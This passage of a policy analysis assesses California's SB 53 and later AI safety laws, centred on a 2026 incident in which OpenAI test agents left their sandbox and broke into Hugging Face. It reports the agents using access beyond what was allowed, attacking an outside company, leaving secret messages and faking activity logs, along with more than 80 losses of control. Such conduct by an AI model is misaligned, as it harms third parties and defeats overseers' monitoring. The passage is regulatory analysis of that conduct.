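OpenAI's defense also depends on the model's lack of autonomy, but the company admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and used other tests as a proxy. The outside evidence it reported was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work, while the security company Irregular found that it solved no problems in a test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also said that its internal monitoring checked the model's activity only after the fact and would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards, which comes close to conceding the violation if the Midas Project's reading is right.

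SB 53's exception for good-faith statements might protect what OpenAI told the public, but it does not apply to the duty to follow the framework. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the companies' documents, had noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation, and this case did not clarify this. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint since.

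Disclosure partly worked in this case. An outside group found the discrepancy within days because the framework and the system card were both public. The matter then stalled, much as Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned when it criticized the law for having no systematic check on compliance.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents running on its GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The agents left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for information that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

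Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only one of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident could apply, the one for deceptive behavior. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each element of that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

To qualify, a model must first use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done this, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They may simply have used every available means to complete the task.

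The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena considered this element arguably met because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking within a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this reads the exclusion too broadly.

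Finally, the behavior must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena found this the hardest element to satisfy, because an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. They also noted that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the potential harm.

The case for reporting later grew stronger. In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs looks very much like deception to get around a developer's monitoring. Whether the last element was met is still open to argument, but it concerns risk rather than damage done. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models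 that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both on a small scale.

State officials took the narrower view. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, before the investigation came out, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the agency told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is sensible, because technology companies are attacked all the time and routine reports could overwhelm an agency. But it fits this case poorly, because a developer lost control of its own models and they attacked someone else. A narrow rule could require reports of such events without covering routine attacks.

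Arnold and Llerena's main criticism was that a company does not have to report anything until it knows whether its model was deceptive and what the behavior implies about catastrophic risk, even though the purpose of a report is to help find out. Even a mandatory report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, whose Carnegie report generally defends SB 53, accept that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

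The state may have learned something from developers' confidential summaries of internal risk, but the public cannot tell. In April, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that there was also little guidance on what developers should disclose about the models they use internally.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which analyzed SB 53 and added audits to it. At the August hearing, seven months after the law took effect, she said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", though she did not identify a violation.

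The break-in may have involved a different violation of SB 53. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, at which the company promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported that several safety advocates thought the models had reached this level. If they had, and OpenAI kept developing them without specifying those safeguards, it would have broken its framework whether or not the incident was reportable. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met a plain reading of the definition, but acknowledged that it was vague. One version of the definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it is unclear whether the models used in July would qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold.

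Johnston also returned to his February complaint. OpenAI had said then that the extra safeguards were unnecessary without long-range autonomy, but its models had since operated on their own for days. OpenAI has now introduced a monitoring system for its newer Astra model that covers training and evaluation and can interrupt dangerous activity. This is closer to what the Midas Project wanted, but the company adopted it after the attack.

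### Whether SB 1047 would have applied

In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident and that the people who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction were wrong.

The text of SB 1047 mostly supports him. It defined a reportable safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in any of four ways:

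- a model autonomously did something that no user had requested;
- someone stole, misused or gained unauthorized access to a model's weights, or the weights escaped;
- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
- someone used a model without authorization to cause critical harm or materially assist it.

The first and third descriptions fit the break-in well. OpenAI told its models to hack, but it did not tell them to attack another company, and the controls meant to contain them failed. The definition did not require deception or injury and made no exception for evaluations.

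Under SB 1047, OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, a term the bill reserved for disasters such as mass casualties. The last element of SB 53's deception category is a similar requirement, but under SB 1047 it would have been the only serious obstacle, so Wiener is probably right.

A report on the July attack alone might not have mattered much. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to notify the attorney general, and it told the public within days of Hugging Face's announcement. Earlier reports could have been more useful. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Reuters linked its agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. If those events met the definition, the attorney general would have heard about them weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

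Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have allowed the state to start on mandatory audits and made companies do more to prevent a loss of control. This broader claim is harder to assess. The bill's annual audits would have begun in 2026, and the first might not have been finished by July. The bill would have required companies to assess a model and add safeguards before using it, but not if they used it solely for training or reasonable evaluation, which is what OpenAI said it was doing. Its pre-training requirements, such as securing the model and being able to shut it down, would have been more relevant.

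Audits would at least have made outside scrutiny depend less on the company's permission. METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. Their work covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the break-in, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. Bonta also says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled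 on the allegations.

Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the opening pages of the complaint mention SB 53. However, the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, and the state may be able to use a breach of SB 53 to prove one. Bonta's allegations that OpenAI misled the public and failed to follow its own policies are also close to what SB 53 prohibits. But SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, and Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates, so he needed much older laws that were not written with AI in mind.

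Supporters of SB 53 have a harder time dismissing the 80 losses of control. The law is supposed to give the state evidence about dangerous behavior, but most of these events probably fell outside its reporting rules, as Cal OES concluded about the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Bonta's office had to use subpoenas instead. According to Bonta, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

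## Did a modest law lead to stronger ones or stand in their way?

By December 2026 two other states had enacted laws similar to SB 53, and Newsom was asking for powers that went beyond the bill he had vetoed. Both developments fit the hope that a modest law leads to stronger ones. But New York's law had been tougher before its governor insisted on rewriting it to resemble California's, and Newsom changed his position only after AI agents had hacked outside companies.

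### What could have passed in 2025

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as what California's political process accepted, a law requiring transparency and incident reporting without substantive safety mandates. Any law that passes is one the political process accepted, so this description doesn't tell us whether the process would have accepted a stronger one.

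The Legislature probably would have passed SB 53 with the delayed audits. It had already passed audits and shutdown duties in SB 1047, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the audit clause to SB 53 in July 2025 and approved the bill 10-0. It is less certain that Newsom would have signed it, but he might have. His veto message had mainly criticized how SB 1047 chose which models to cover, and his own working group had favored outside checks.

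The technology industry was putting more money into politics before the September amendments. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* cited a report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections within a year. Two new super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, had also appeared. Meta set up one, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed the other, Leading the Future. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also linked the weakening of the bill to the industry's lobbying. This pressure explains why the sponsors gave way, but it doesn't show whether they had to.

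A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models probably could not have become law in 2025, since Newsom had vetoed one the year before. An audit requirement with a delayed start might have passed. Losing it has made little difference so far, because nobody would have audited OpenAI under that clause before 2030.

Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 may have delayed stronger laws more than settling for SB 53 did. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by about two years. The dates support that estimate, since SB 1047's annual audits would have begun in 2026. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a post on LessWrong, so an audit law passed in 2027 would ordinarily start in 2028. The estimate assumes that SB 1047 would have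 survived lawsuits and federal opposition, and it does not include any delay from settling for SB 53. By 2025, with SB 1047 already vetoed, advocates who held out for audits risked ending the year with no law.

### New York and Illinois

New York nearly tested what happens when a legislature holds out for a stronger law. The RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, was much stricter than SB 53 when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Without Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, the bill would have died at the end of the year. She signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it in the new year to bring it closer to SB 53.

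| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act with the agreed amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | More than $100 million spent on computing | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Release banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
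| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The amended version of New York's RAISE Act is still somewhat stronger than SB 53. Developers must describe their safety measures "in detail", which leaves less room for the vague frameworks that California's law allows. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will oversee compliance. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

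SB 53 clearly shaped these amendments, while the incidents of summer 2026 came too late to affect them. Hochul first proposed replacing nearly the whole bill with a version of the California law. Legislators resisted and kept the 72-hour deadline and the enforcement office, but they lost the ban and 90 percent of the maximum fines. This is the best evidence so far for the worry that a weak law limits later ones, because Hochul could cut the bill down and still say that New York had joined California in regulating frontier AI.

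New York's example isn't conclusive, because nobody knows what Governor Kathy Hochul would have done with the RAISE Act if California had passed nothing. The technology industry was lobbying against the bill, and eight days before she signed it President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Without a California statute to copy, Hochul might have let the bill die, or she might have found it harder to argue for weakening what her legislature had passed so much.

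Illinois followed with SB 315, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring both that law and New York's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October review of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, says all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Supporters of a first step can fairly count this as a success. Two years earlier, Californians were arguing over whether a state should regulate frontier AI at all, and now a right-leaning think tank accepts that developers should have to disclose what they do about safety.

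But New York and Illinois copied the weakest part of SB 53, its definition of a critical safety incident, along with the rest. An escape like the one in July 2026 would therefore raise the same doubts in all three states about whether it meets the definition. A shared definition may also be harder to fix, because developers can object that the first state to change it would create the patchwork of rules they have long complained about.

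### OpenAI changes its position

In August 2026, about a month after the break-in at Hugging Face became public, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This was a large change, because in 2025 the company had sought an easier way to comply with state rules. It had not registered as an opponent of SB 53, although *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin 2026) described it as a law the company had opposed.

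The incidents are the obvious reason OpenAI proposed amending SB 53. Its own models had just attacked another company, and opposing state oversight had become much harder to defend. SB 53 played a smaller part by giving OpenAI an existing law it could propose to amend.

One could also suspect that OpenAI made the request to burden its rivals. After the break-in, it had to improve its safeguards anyway, so a rule that made competitors do the same would add relatively little to its own expenses. Those competitors would mostly be other very large companies, since SB 53 exempts smaller ones from most of its duties. OpenAI's motive matters little if the safeguards are worth having, but it matters more when lawmakers write the details, because a company can then push for the safeguards it already has.

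### Laws for auditors, but no audits

In September, Newsom signed two laws on outside checks on AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for recognizing independent verification organizations with enough technical expertise to assess AI models for safety. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and reporting.

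Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires AI developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 lets a company volunteer for one. If someone later sues the company over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability, as Moses explains. This gives companies a mild incentive to be audited. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register, but only from 2029.

The incidents did not produce these bills. The Senate had already passed SB 813 by 31-7 when the Assembly privacy committee analysed it in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) for a hearing on 1 July, two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It is also hard to credit SB 53 for the bills. The two laws help fill the gap left by its lack of audits, but that gap would have existed without SB 53. Their main value is practical, because a state needs enough qualified auditors before it can make audits compulsory.

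### Newsom's order and the November report

On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the Government Operations Agency, which was already responsible for the verification program, until 1 May 2027 to publish application rules for the new organizations. It also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, with advice from national experts and Cal OES. The agency had to consider at least four changes:

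- placing independent verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers for regular audits;
- independent checks of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already produce;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an outside organization would test on an ongoing basis;
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover loss of control, including the recent cases.

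The first and third of these revive parts of SB 1047. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributed the governor's change of mind to public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies, and an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. She also noted that Newsom is a likely presidential contender in 2028, which gives him a reason to be seen acting where Trump has not.

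The order itself gives much the same reasons. It cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and hacking by AI agents that in some cases went undetected for months. It credits SB 53 with setting "baseline requirements" but does not say that companies' disclosures under the law prompted the review. Ten months after Wiener said he had no plans to update the act, the governor wanted proposals within 60 days, mostly because the models' behavior had changed.

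Still, SB 53 made the order easier to write. Two of the four proposals would change existing duties by adding a check to documents companies must already produce and by widening a definition in the statute. The requirement for audits inside laboratories uses SB 53's category of large frontier developers. Without the law, Newsom's agencies would have had to work out whom to regulate and what to inspect before working out how to inspect it. The idea of compulsory shutdown came from SB 1047, an earlier bill that failed.

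The agency's 85-page report, published on 18 November, proposes that the state set minimum standards for AI companies and that independent organizations test and verify models during training, development and release. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and keep verified plans for containing a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

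These proposals go further than SB 1047 in at least two ways. The report recommends giving an official a general emergency power to order a model shut down. The 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but it did not give any official that power. It also did not limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The report would also apply the heaviest duties to more companies. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, welcomed a recommendation that heavy spending on AI research be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. That would correct one of SB 53's odder features, which lets a well-funded company escape most of the law because it has little revenue so far.

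Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the report excellent, but pointed out that it leaves lawmakers to decide who selects and pays the verification organizations. That decision could determine whether the audits are useful. If developers can choose their auditors and replace strict ones, auditors will have a reason to be lenient. Bullock also thought the value of the new incident rules would depend heavily on the statute's wording, as it did with SB 53. His comments and AVERI's come from a press release by the governor's office, which collected praise rather than objections.

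None of the report's proposals is law yet. Newsom's term ends in early January, and he has considered calling a special session of the Legislature. In late November he said he was "ready to go" but needed legislative leaders to agree first, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). On 1 December he said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, and he would issue another order the following week so agencies could start preparing for them. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported that he thought the bills could pass within a few months.

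His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority. He said California had the first frontier AI safety law in the country but "does not yet have the strongest". A bill would need an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote to take effect at once. SB 53 got 45 votes in the 80-member Assembly, nine short of two-thirds. The incidents may have changed enough minds since then, but a stronger bill could also lose some members who supported a mild one.

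### Federal law as a floor or a ceiling

Congress could still stop California from going further. The federal campaign against state AI laws began before the incidents. In December 2025, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026), Trump ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws. The Justice Department announced the task force in January. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous AI rules. SB 53 was one of many state laws that helped provoke this, and it has remained in force. But a lawsuit against a strict new law might be more likely to succeed than one against a disclosure law that much of the industry accepts.

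A friendlier federal proposal could limit California more. In June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, published a plan for what it called "reverse federalism". Congress would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then bar the states from making their own rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated commentary on the plan, says the plan would also strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models. The state laws clearly influenced the plan, which takes its content from them.

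This would be an improvement for the 47 states that have no comparable law, but a loss for California if it blocked the standards, audits and shutdown powers the state is now considering. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in November 2025 that SB 53 would be inadequate as a national standard, and the plan shows that the worry was realistic. A modest state law is most likely to prevent stronger ones when Congress copies it and forbids the states to add anything.

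Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, was circulating its own federal bill in October 2026. Politico published the confidential draft, which would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and promised to revise it. Several states had passed their own laws, which gave companies a reason to want a single federal rule, and the summer's incidents probably made Congress more willing to consider one. The harm from overriding state laws would depend on the federal law's scope. A law that overrides only conflicting state rules could leave California free to demand more, but one that covers all of frontier safety could void both SB 53 and whatever replaces it.

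The White House has meanwhile relied on voluntary promises. Under an accord signed in September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. If they comply, they will have auditors more than three years before the clause that California dropped would have required them. SB 53 probably did not prompt the accord, since it requires no auditors, and the incidents are a better explanation. The accord also weakens the argument that audits were impractical, although a company that hires an auditor voluntarily can limit what the auditor sees or end the arrangement.

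When Newsom released the November report, he called on Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or at least treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California cannot guarantee that, because Congress could preempt either SB 53 or a stronger successor.
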